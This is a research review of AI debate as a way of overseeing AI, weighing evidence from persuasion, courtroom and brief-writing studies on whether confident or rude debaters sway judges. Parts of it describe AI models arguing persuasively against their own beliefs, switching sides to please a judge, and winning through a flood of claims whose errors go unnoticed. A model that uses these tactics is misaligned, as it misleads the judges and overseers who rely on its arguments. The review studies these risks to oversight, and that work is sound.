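A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer isn't lying when it defends that answer, and may argue as well as an honest opponent defending the right one. In experiments with an answer key, defending the wrong answer counts as lying regardless of belief, so Carro and colleagues compared debaters by what they believed. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated both sides before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy.

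All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is hard. But when they had another model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it preferred the arguments that went against the debater's beliefs, even though that side tended to lose the debates. GPT-5 found these arguments clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

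Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt the comparison applies to AI systems. The judge's own opinions may also explain the losses. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of which models argued or which side each took. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater defending its own opinion will often be defending the judge's too. It would then win more often without being any better at telling the truth than at lying.

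In this study, an attacking argument is one that goes after the opponent's case, and it can be polite, so the result is not evidence that aggression loses debates. The study also did not control how much the debaters attacked, so the effect of attacking is mixed up with the effect of belief.

Another finding counts against the equilibrium argument, which assumes that a debater who is free to choose a side will choose the truth because it is easiest to defend. Carro and colleagues let models pick a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely switched without the description.

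### Why higher accuracy doesn't rule out an effect of style

None of these experiments varied tone while keeping everything else the same. They show that judges usually do better with two debaters than with one adviser, but that could happen without the opponent exposing any empty rhetoric.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from the debaters' matched styles. In most of the experiments with AI debaters, both sides were copies of the same model working from nearly identical instructions, so they probably sounded alike. When two debaters are equally confident, their confidence gives the judge little reason to favor either one, even if the judge is easily swayed by it. A consultant has no opponent to offset its confidence. This part of debate's advantage could disappear if one debater learned to bluster and the other didn't.

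A second debater contributes evidence as well as rebuttals. When debaters write simultaneously, a debate that ends after one round contains no replies. Yet Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that their model judges did best after one or two. Much of the benefit for model judges seems to come from reading a second case, whether or not it answers the first.

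People may benefit more from the replies. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, 25% of the wrong verdicts came after the judge had stopped at a single round. It is hard to tell whether stopping early caused the mistakes without knowing how many correct verdicts also came after one round.

The same study comes closest to measuring style directly. The researchers read the human debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled each mistake with one or more causes. They blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of the mistakes in each format, or about two cases each. In 13% of the debate mistakes, the judge had put too much weight on superficial features of how the honest debater behaved. Far more often, the honest debater had left out important evidence (46%) or the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%).

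These figures suggest that style was rarely the obvious reason for an error when people debated over quoted text. Two cases on each side are too few to show whether an opponent made any difference. The method would also miss cases where a confident tone helped the honest debater win, because nobody examined correct verdicts. It may also have missed judges who were swayed by tone but sincerely believed that the evidence had persuaded them.

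A judge can be more accurate with debate than with consultancy and still reward bluster. Suppose a judge is right 74% of the time with consultancy and 84% of the time with debate when both debaters write plainly. Suppose also that a debater who blusters against a plain opponent wins 6 percentage points more often. If only the wrong side blusters, accuracy with debate falls to 78%. A developer comparing that with 74% would rightly conclude that debate improves accuracy, but could miss the effect of bluster.

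## The argument that overconfidence and rudeness cost a speaker credibility

The pessimistic and optimistic views both assume that a forceful manner helps a debater unless the opponent counters it. Research on persuasion supports a third view, that listeners also limit this advantage themselves. On this view, listeners trust a confident speaker provisionally, withdraw that trust when they learn the confidence was misplaced, and think less of people who are rude. If judges react this way, bluster and contempt are risky tactics, and training debaters on judges' verdicts might even discourage them.

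### Confidence as a stand-in for knowledge

Confidence does persuade people, at least at first. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's press release about the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers assessed 24 stocks and that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one. Both advisers had called the same number of stocks correctly.

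Price and Stone called this tendency the confidence heuristic. People assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, confidence affected how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made.

The confidence heuristic doesn't seem to depend on voices or faces, which written debates lack. In a later experiment with pairs who shared an interest in finding the right answer, Pulford and colleagues found similar effects whether partners talked face to face or by instant message, which suggests that the effect comes mostly from the words. They expect confidence to matter most when people can't easily put their reasons into words, as when they judge whether two faces look alike. Sounding confident may be unnecessary when a speaker can demonstrate the answer.

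According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied more. A debater facing a reflective judge might therefore do better to sound sure of its strong points and hedge its weak ones.

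### What happens when the error comes out

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how an exposed mistake affects a confident speaker's credibility. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a trial transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the students' transcripts, the witness wrongly claimed that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was.

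In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They initially found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. The error was unrelated to the accident, but it still reduced people's trust in the confident witness's account of it. Similarly, a debater caught overclaiming on a minor point could lose the judge's trust on the main one. That would help the judge reach the right answer if the debater was wrong on the main point, but it could also make an honest debater lose because of a careless mistake about a trivial detail.

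MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that confidence is influential because people presume it is a valid sign of accuracy. When people get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they use that evidence instead.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that a confident speaker loses more credibility than a hesitant one for the same mistake because confidence works like a pledge. The speaker accepts a loss of reputation if the message turns out to be wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In their first three experiments, participants tended to follow a confident sender over an unconfident one who gave the same advice, then trusted the unconfident sender more once the advice proved bad. To check that participants weren't simply annoyed at having followed bad advice, the researchers also compared senders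 trusted for their confidence with senders trusted for their competence, and found that trust in the confident senders fell further.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested the effects of being wrong and being unjustified separately. Their participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident who disagreed about which driver was at fault. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure. In one experiment, with 108 people, the identification turned out to be wrong, and participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the other, with 109 people, the identification was right, but security footage showed that the passenger's back had been turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face. At each stage, participants chose which witness's statement to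 believe.

| What participants had learned | Chose the confident witness (wrong, good evidence) | Chose the confident witness (right, weak evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| The statements alone | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the identification was right | 22% | 74% |
| What the witnesses could have seen | 63% | 49% |

The twin didn't fully restore the mistaken witness's credibility, which fell from 4.38 to 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 6 and then recovered to 4.07. Still, people mostly penalized confidence that went beyond the evidence, even when the answer was correct.

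Overconfidence can hurt even a debater who is right. If the ferry in the invented dispute did leave before the warning, an opponent could still damage the credibility of the debater who called this "beyond any doubt" without strong evidence.

### The error has to be visible

All of these penalties depend on the listener finding out that the speaker was overconfident. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, showed that a speaker can escape the penalty if nobody can say exactly what the speaker was confident about.

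In one experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs, with a chance at a $50 prize. Some read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and the other expected to have scored below average. The rest watched videos in which the candidates gave background information about themselves and showed confidence, or a lack of it, only through posture, gaze and voice. Just over two thirds of each group picked the confident candidate. Then everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of those who had read the statements picked the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had watched the videos still picked the confident one.

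The cautious candidate's written statement had correctly predicted a poor score, so people may have switched partly to reward good self-knowledge. The confident candidate's own rating fell further in the written version, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.054).

To test whether people forgive confident body language simply because it is appealing, Tenney and colleagues ran another experiment, with 536 participants after exclusions, in which everyone saw the same silent behavior. Some participants believed the candidates were doing the practice round, and others believed they were rating products online. When the confident behavior seemed to be about the practice round, the share choosing the confident candidate dropped from 83% to 47% after the bad score came out. When it seemed to be about the products, the share dropped only from 77% to 63%. Deniability protected the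 confident candidate, who had never clearly claimed to be good at the task.

A text debater can't convey confidence through posture, but it can through vague language. An opponent can attack the claim "The ferry left first, beyond any doubt," but "Anyone who has worked around harbors will see where this is going" sounds just as sure and gives the opponent nothing to refute. If judges penalize only the first kind of sentence, training could teach debaters to express confidence in their framing instead of their claims. This is an extrapolation, since the written statements in these experiments were all specific.

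Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the visibility condition directly. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, heard an adviser's estimate and then revised their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Independently of that, some were right about five photographs in a row and others were wrong about all five. The researchers measured persuasion as the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

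persuasion = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|.

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, for a score of 0.75.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They rated confident advisers who were wrong as the least credible of all. The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate their adviser had been. Some got this feedback free, some could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they were earning toward a prize, and some got none. These are the average persuasion scores:

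| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, people moved further toward advisers who were right, and the difference between confident and hesitant advisers could be due to chance. With no feedback, people moved much further toward confident advisers, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference.

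The middle row may be the most troubling for debate. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% paid for feedback on the adviser at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence discouraged the checking that could have shown it was unjustified. A judge who can ask questions, open a source or request another round must similarly decide whether checking is worth the trouble.

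A debate gives the judge something between free feedback and none. The opponent supplies objections, but the judge still has to decide whether they are sound. In the witness and adviser experiments, the researchers told participants about the error, and participants had no reason to doubt it, whereas a debate judge hears about an error from a rival who is trying to win. If the dispute is over a quotation that software can verify, the judge is much like a participant with free feedback. But developers most want debate for questions that nobody can settle, where the judge is closer to having no feedback.

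Reputation also depends on memory. People who catch a colleague bluffing can discount what that colleague says next month, but a judge that reads every debate afresh can penalize only what comes to light in that debate. A bluff that succeeds in one debate therefore doesn't hurt the debater's credibility in later ones.

### Rudeness and regard for the speaker

Listeners notice rudeness at once, so it is more likely than overconfidence to cost a speaker credibility when they don't know the correct answer. But liking a speaker, trusting a speaker and adopting the speaker's opinion are different things, and the best-known studies of incivility measured regard for the speaker, not whether anyone changed their mind about the point in dispute.

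In *The New Videomalaise*, Mutz and Reeves (2005) hired actors to play political candidates in a televised discussion. The candidates made the same arguments in two versions, one polite and one in which they interrupted and raised their voices. Across three laboratory experiments, the uncivil version lowered viewers' trust in politics and politicians, although it held their interest better. Because both candidates were rude in the uncivil version, the experiments don't test whether viewers find a rude speaker less credible than a polite opponent.

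*The Montagu Principle* (Frimer and Skitka, 2018) comes closer because it examined the reputation of the person being rude. The title refers to Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's remark that civility costs nothing and buys everything. Frimer and Skitka found that uncivil remarks lowered approval of the politicians who made them, even among their own supporters, which is evidence against the common belief that insults please a speaker's own side.

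Yet politicians keep insulting one another, possibly because incivility wins them likes and retweets. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to score 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted since 2009. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and politicians who got more of this feedback later posted more uncivil tweets. The study is observational, so something else about those tweets may have attracted the attention. But it describes a plausible case of people learning rudeness from a reward signal while the wider public disapproves of it.

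The two Frimer studies can both be right, because the people who like a tweet are mostly those who chose to follow its author, while a survey also reaches people who didn't. A debate judge, unlike either group, has to read both sides and choose an answer, and may vote for a debater it finds unpleasant. So the incivility research supports only the claim that rudeness lowers regard for a speaker and could make a debater lose when the judge has little else to go on.

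In Sah and colleagues' second study, how credible people found an adviser correlated only weakly (0.20) with how far they followed the advice. Participants who could have bought feedback but never did rated their advisers' credibility fairly low, yet they moved about twice as far toward a confident adviser as toward a hesitant one (0.83 compared with 0.42). Because these participants chose not to buy feedback, they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, someone who asked them whether they trusted their advisers would have badly underestimated how much the advisers' confidence affected their guesses. Surveys of debate judges could be misleading in the same way.

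### Written arguments and formal debates

Studies of real arguments do measure changes of opinion, but without experimental control. On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compared replies that earned a delta with similar replies to the same post that didn't. Successful replies tended to use different words from the original post, which may mean they brought in new information. They also contained more hedges, which Tan and colleagues suggest can make an argument easier to accept by softening it.

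That fits the third view, but the setting favors modesty. People who post on the forum have said they are open to persuasion, and its rules forbid rude or hostile comments, so the study provides little evidence about contempt. Commenters also chose their own wording, and those who hedged may have been more careful thinkers with better arguments, in which case adding "probably" to a bad argument wouldn't help.

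In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) analyzed 118 Oxford-style debates, a more combative format in which two teams argue for and against a motion and the audience votes before and after. The team that gains more votes wins. A model that used only linguistic features predicted the winner 66% of the time. A model that also estimated how strong each side's topics were and how style and content interacted reached 74%. Winning sides tended to have stronger arguments.

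Content evidently matters, but the model inferred which arguments were "stronger" from how audiences voted, not from whether the arguments were true. A misleading argument that regularly won people over would count as strong. The 8-point gap also doesn't measure how much content matters compared with style, since a team with good material may speak differently because of it.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested whether assertive wording affects how well people notice mistakes. The researchers prompted language models to write more or less assertively and had crowdworkers mark the errors in the output. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than expert annotators did, and they were especially likely to miss errors in assertive text.

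This is a serious problem for the third view. An overconfident speaker loses credibility only after a listener notices the error, and assertive wording made errors harder for the crowdworkers to notice. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, as we would expect if assertiveness hides more errors than it exposes. However, the crowdworkers had no opponent to point out the mistakes.

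### How much the quantity of claims explains

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points to a factor other than manner. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, among them four world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

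The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI models averaged 294 words and took under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the average number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared.

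Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes similar results from large experiments in 2025, in which AI persuasion depended mainly on how factually rich the models' writing was, not on personalization or model size.

The evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion isn't conclusive. Limiting the models also made their messages shorter and slower, so it didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, although claims predicted persuasion better than word counts did. Coached debaters made 54% more claims per conversation but weren't significantly more persuasive. That increase was only about 1.6 claims, which may have been too few to matter.

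Confident wording explained little of the AI models' advantage over the human persuaders. The models used fewer hedges than the humans did, but also fewer words that strengthen a claim, such as "absolutely". Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce the models' advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, emphatic wording did account for part of a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders.

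These findings fit poorly with the pessimists' worry about tone, but they give the third view little support either. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners can't penalize errors they don't notice, and they can miss many in a rapid stream of claims. The researchers also suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, making many arguments is itself a form of rhetorical dominance that requires neither bluster nor insults.

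Each listener in these experiments heard only one side, as a judge does in consultancy. Tone could matter more in a debate between two copies of the same model under the same word limit. They can make about the same number of claims, so neither gains much from volume, and the judge has to decide on the quality of the evidence and on manner. It is hard to predict from Hackenburg's conversations how much manner would count, because the researchers told all the models in the policy experiments to persuade by providing information, and told none to bluster or sneer.

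## What courtroom research shows about an advocate's manner

Courts are the closest human parallel to AI debate. Two paid advocates argue for opposing outcomes, and a judge or jury with no direct knowledge of the events picks one. Like AI debaters, lawyers have a reason to adopt any manner that wins. Psychologists have spent decades varying lawyers' manner in mock trials.

The parallel between courtrooms and AI debate is loose. In court, rules of evidence keep some material from the jury, and lawyers can cross-examine the witnesses who supply the facts. An AI debater both reports the evidence and argues from it. A lawyer who misleads a court also risks professional sanctions, while a debater faces only the penalties that its designers or judge impose.

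Courts also seldom have a known correct answer against which to check a decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. A mock trial can therefore show that a style wins votes, but it usually can't show whether those votes were mistakes.

Courts also treat manner as relevant. In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) point out that the rules of evidence control what witnesses may say but place few limits on how they say it. A standard California instruction allowed jurors to consider a witness's demeanor when deciding whether to believe the testimony.

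### Powerful and powerless speech

In the summer of 1974, Conley and colleagues recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina. Some witnesses, especially poor and less educated ones, spoke in what the researchers called a "powerless" style. They hedged, hesitated, called the lawyer "sir" and made statements sound like questions. They also used many intensifiers, words such as "very" and "definitely" that normally add force. Expert witnesses and well-educated, white-collar men tended to use a plainer, "powerful" style. A powerful speaker who was asked how long she had waited for an ambulance would answer "Twenty minutes," while a powerless one would say that it seemed like about twenty minutes.

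To test the effect on listeners, the researchers had actors record the same testimony in both styles, once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. The powerful version of the woman's testimony had 2 hedges and no intensifiers, and the powerless version had 22 hedges and 35 intensifiers. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one of the four recordings and rated the witness on a scale from −5 to +5.

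| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful style did better on every measure, although the difference in how convincing the woman seemed fell just short of statistical significance.

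This supports the pessimists' claim that manner affects credibility, but it doesn't mean emphatic language helps. The powerful witnesses used no intensifiers, so a debater who fills every sentence with "clearly" and "definitely" might sound more like the powerless ones.

The recordings changed several features at once, so the experiment can't show which of them had the negative effect. Two of them, hesitation and rising intonation, are mostly absent from written debates. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) reports a narrower test in a simulated trial. Speakers came across as most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and hesitations, and these features also affected listeners' perceptions of guilt.

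Conley and colleagues worried that the style put low-status witnesses at a disadvantage. A hedge can be a sign of doubt, but a juror who takes it that way may misjudge a witness who always hedges. Judges could make the same mistake with an AI debater that hedges out of habit rather than because its evidence is weak.

Trying too hard to impress also backfired for witnesses. One ambulance attendant in the Durham trials said "seventy-two hours" instead of "three days" and "comatose" instead of "knocked out". When actors recreated testimony in this stilted style, listeners rated the witness's competence at −0.09, compared with 2.19 for ordinary formal speech.

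### Aggression and dominance

An advocate's aggression might affect listeners differently from a witness's. Hahn and Clayton (1996) studied aggression in attorneys in *Effects of Attorney Presentation Style, Attorney Gender, and Juror Gender*. They had 135 undergraduates read a summary of an assault-and-robbery case and watch a video of a male or female defense attorney questioning a witness either aggressively or passively.

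In one experiment, aggressive attorneys won more favorable verdicts than passive ones, but their manner influenced only male participants, especially when the attorney was a man. According to *Traditional Gender Roles and Backlash Against Female Attorneys Expressing Anger in Court*, aggressive men had more success than passive men or women of either style, but the experiment didn't clearly show a backlash against aggressive women.

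Aggression didn't change how competent the attorneys seemed overall, so a survey measuring only competence would have missed the effect on verdicts. But the experiment was small for such a detailed result, since dividing 135 people by the attorney's style, the attorney's gender and their own gender leaves an average of about 17 in each group. It also compared aggression only with passivity, so a calm but firm attorney might have done as well as an aggressive one.

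In *Cross-examination of the expert witness*, Gibbs, Sigal and colleagues (1989) showed 91 psychology students a simulated damages trial in which a defense attorney cross-examined a psychologist. The attorney was hostile or not, and asked either leading questions, which suggest their own answers, or more open ones. Students thought the attorney least effective when the attorney combined hostility with leading questions, or a non-hostile manner with open ones. Perhaps the first combination seemed like bullying and the second seemed feeble. Neither hostility nor question type affected the verdict, according to a later review by Diamond, Casper and colleagues (1996) in *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial*.

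Conley's team studied dominance in cross-examinations where the lawyer and witness talked over each other. When the lawyer usually kept talking until the witness gave up, listeners rated the lawyer's fairness at 0.41, compared with 2.00 when the witness usually prevailed, and thought the lawyer less intelligent. They even rated the lawyer's control of the testimony lower when the lawyer won most of the clashes (1.23) than when nobody interrupted (2.90).

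The ratings concern the lawyer and not the verdict, so these results don't show that a lawyer who interrupts loses cases. Together, the experiments suggest that an aggressive advocate can win votes in some circumstances and lose goodwill in others. They are too small and too different from one another to predict which would happen in an AI debate. The aggression was also aimed mainly at witnesses, whereas an uncivil debater insults its opponent.

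Diamond and colleagues used a more realistic sample of 1,925 people called for jury service in Cook County, Illinois. Each watched a videotaped trial of about 75 minutes, either a price-fixing case or a death penalty hearing, and some then deliberated as juries. In 94 recorded deliberations, jurors mentioned the attorneys about four times per case, and only about 7% of those comments were personal reactions to an attorney. Most of the rest concerned the evidence, legal fees, strategy or lawyers in general.

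Diamond and colleagues considered whether their actors had been dull. But when experienced antitrust attorneys performed the price-fixing case live before an audience of colleagues, the jurors barely mentioned them either. The researchers acknowledge, though, that people can be influenced by things they don't mention or even notice.

Attorneys can also try to dominate a trial by framing the case first. When Diamond and colleagues asked 125 jurors for a tentative verdict throughout the death penalty hearing, 30% changed their minds at least once after the opening statements, though one trial manual asserts that 80% to 90% of jurors reach their final verdict during or just after them. Most of the jurors who never switched had settled on a verdict after the prosecutor's opening statement. But that statement accurately described the evidence to come, so their consistency doesn't show that framing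 outweighed the evidence.

### The expert who was certain

In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, a 1983 death penalty case, the US Supreme Court reasoned, much like optimists about debate, that the adversary process would expose the weaknesses in expert testimony. A psychiatrist had testified that there was a "one-hundred percent and absolute chance" that the defendant would commit more violent crimes. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that about two out of three predictions of long-term violence were wrong, but the majority still allowed such testimony.

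Diamond and colleagues tested that trust. In their mock death penalty hearing, a prosecution psychiatrist testified that the defendant was certain to kill again. Some jurors saw a weak cross-examination, in which the defense attorney established only that the psychiatrist usually testified for the prosecution. Others saw a strong one, in which the attorney got the psychiatrist to agree that the best research found two out of three such predictions wrong, and pointed out that he hadn't used standard diagnostic methods. The psychiatrist replied that he was still confident in his own predictions.

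In a smaller study, jurors gave their reactions as the trial went along. These are their answers just after the cross-examination, with ratings on seven-point scales:

| Jurors' reaction | Weak cross-examination | Strong cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the defense attorney | 4.05 | 5.28 |
| Rating of the psychiatrist | 5.12 | 4.54 |
| Share favoring death | 52.1% | 52.3% |

The strong cross-examination impressed people without changing their votes. The drop in the psychiatrist's rating was borderline significant. In the main study, where jurors gave ratings only at the end of the trial, that drop disappeared, as did much of the attorney's advantage. The strength of the cross-examination again didn't affect the share of jurors favoring a death sentence.

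In another version, the psychiatrist put the chance of serious future violence at about one in three, and jurors' support for the death penalty fell to 38.7%, significantly lower than when he claimed certainty. The extreme claim therefore influenced the sentence, and a good rebuttal didn't remove that influence. Confident tone alone can't explain the difference, because "certain" and "one in three" are different predictions. But the result is a serious concern for debate, which relies on rebuttals to correct such overclaiming.

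Confident witnesses did lose credibility in the experiments by Tenney and others, perhaps because participants knew for certain that the witnesses had been wrong. The Cook County jurors learned that predictions like the psychiatrist's were usually wrong, but nobody could show that this one was. *Can Ziskin Withstand His Own Criticisms* reports a similar result from a simulated insanity trial with 350 participants. A widely promoted method for attacking expert witnesses didn't devastate the expert's credibility, though its inventor had claimed it would.

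Rebuttal worked better in an earlier experiment that Diamond and colleagues describe, in which a defense attorney promised an alibi witness who never appeared. The promise alone made mock jurors less inclined to convict, but that advantage disappeared when the prosecutor pointed out the witness's absence. Jurors could confirm this from their own memory of the trial, but they had no comparable way to test a psychiatric prediction.

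### Heated language in briefs

Appeals resemble AI debates more than trials do. The two sides submit written arguments, called briefs, usually under a word limit, and professional judges decide the case. Researchers can compare thousands of briefs with the outcomes of their cases, though they can't assign lawyers to write in a particular style.

In a 2008 study, Long and Christensen counted intensifiers such as "clearly" and "obviously" in briefs and judicial opinions. They examined civil cases in Utah and then 400 randomly chosen state and federal appeals, according to *Don't Write Like a Loser!*, a column for Arizona lawyers (Salmon, 2018). Parties whose briefs used more intensifiers tended to lose more often, especially if they had brought the appeal.

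In *An empirical analysis of emotional language in legal briefs*, Escalante, Black and colleagues (2015) used software to count words such as "outrageous" and "wonderful" in the main briefs from 1,677 Supreme Court cases, and then modeled how each justice voted. "Low" and "high" here mean the 10th and 90th percentiles of emotional language.

| Side | Chance of winning a justice's vote, low emotion | High emotion |
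|---|---|---|
| Petitioner, who asked the Court to hear the case | 61% | 56% |
| Respondent | 44% | 37% |

The researchers suggest that emotional language damages a lawyer's credibility with justices, whose training favors logic and legal authority. Their measure counts "wonderful" as much as "outrageous", so it doesn't test for incivility.

Weak cases could also explain both findings, because lawyers who expect to lose may write more heatedly. In an invented example where heated writing has no effect on judges, half of 1,000 appeals are strong and win 70% of the time, and the other half are weak and win 30% of the time. Lawyers write heated briefs in 40% of the strong cases and 60% of the weak ones.

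| Briefs | Strong cases | Weak cases | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 200 | 300 | 140 + 90 = 230 | 46% |
| Calm | 300 | 200 | 210 + 60 = 270 | 54% |

Heated briefs win 8 percentage points less often, a bigger gap than the 5 and 7 points in the Supreme Court study, even though toning them down would not win any more cases. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but only for differences researchers can measure, and nobody has a direct measure of how strong a legal argument is.

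In *When Justices (Subconsciously) Attack*, Long and Christensen (2013) write that the link between intensifiers and losing is "probably not causal". They propose that people write more defensively when they sense they are losing an argument. Dissenting judges also use more intensifiers than judges in the majority, and a dissenter's wording can't have caused a defeat that had already happened. Long and Christensen also found that when the court's own opinion was full of intensifiers, appellants whose briefs were full of them won more often, which fits poorly with a simple penalty for emphasis.

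Confounding can also work in the other direction. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing*, a review that draws partly on an analysis of more than 26,000 Supreme Court briefs, reports that more experienced attorneys used more emotional language in the parties' briefs, other things being equal. Experienced attorneys also tend to win more, so a study that ignored experience could underestimate the harm emotional language does.

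The review also describes research in which male justices penalized emotional language from male authors but rewarded it from female ones. If that finding holds up, an average across all lawyers would hide the effect of the author's gender. Maureen Johnson argues that emotional hooks in the opening paragraphs of excellent briefs do help decide hotly contested Supreme Court cases. A count of emotional words across a whole brief could miss the effect of a single well-placed story.

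### Whether judges differ from jurors

Nobody has shown that professional judges are less easily swayed by manner than jurors. The juror experiments randomly assigned styles but mostly used students as jurors. The studies of judges used real cases, in which researchers couldn't assign styles. Jurors also watched or listened to people, while the appellate judges mostly read.

Conley and colleagues tested both law students and undergraduates in one of their experiments, which allows a rough comparison. Witnesses gave the same evidence either in long answers or in fragments that the lawyer had to draw out with questions. Both groups were sensitive to the difference, and where it mattered they usually preferred the long answers. Law students aren't judges, but these students had some legal training and still responded to style.

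Judges say they dislike overheated writing, and in one survey that Salmon describes, every judge who responded found intensifiers at least mildly irritating. But what judges say they prefer can be a poor guide to how they decide. Sisk and Heise's *Too Many Notes* examines appellate judges' frequent complaint that briefs are too long and that length weakens them. Yet according to the briefing review, the side that files more and longer briefs is more likely to win. This may be because longer briefs contain more useful information, or because richer clients pay for both better lawyers and more pages.

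Professional judges also make intuitive mistakes. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave trial judges short problems with tempting but wrong answers, and many chose the tempting answer. Expertise therefore doesn't necessarily protect judges from mental shortcuts. The problems didn't vary an advocate's manner, so the results aren't evidence about how confident or rude advocates affect judges.

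### How courts restrain advocates

Courts have several ways to keep an advocate's manner in check, but few studies have tested whether they improve decisions.

Instructions to jurors have been tested most directly, and the results are discouraging. Conley and colleagues repeated their experiment on powerful and powerless speech with three sets of instructions: a standard set, one that added a general warning about speech styles, and one that also gave examples, such as starting sentences with "I think that". Neither warning significantly reduced the effect. The male speaker seemed 2.21 points more convincing in the powerful style when jurors had the standard instructions, and 2.57 points more convincing when they had the most specific warning.

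The warnings were mild, however. They let jurors decide whether a witness's style reflected uncertainty, rather than telling them to disregard the style. Instructions may work better when they clarify the question jurors have to answer. In *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) list definitions of key legal terms among the factors that consistently affect decisions.

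Civility rules let courts punish advocates directly. The Supreme Court, for example, requires briefs to be free of "irrelevant, immaterial, or scandalous matter". Emotional language is rare in the briefs it receives, but the briefing review found that the amount stayed fairly constant over time. Measuring the rule's effect would require a comparison with a court that has no such rule.

Punishing a lawyer's incivility can also harm the client. Long and Christensen describe a Utah case in which the state's supreme court refused to consider an apparently valid claim because the lawyer's brief made unfounded attacks on the integrity of the court below. The decision may have deterred other lawyers from making such attacks, but the client got no ruling on the claim. A debate rule that made rude debaters lose automatically could likewise produce wrong verdicts.

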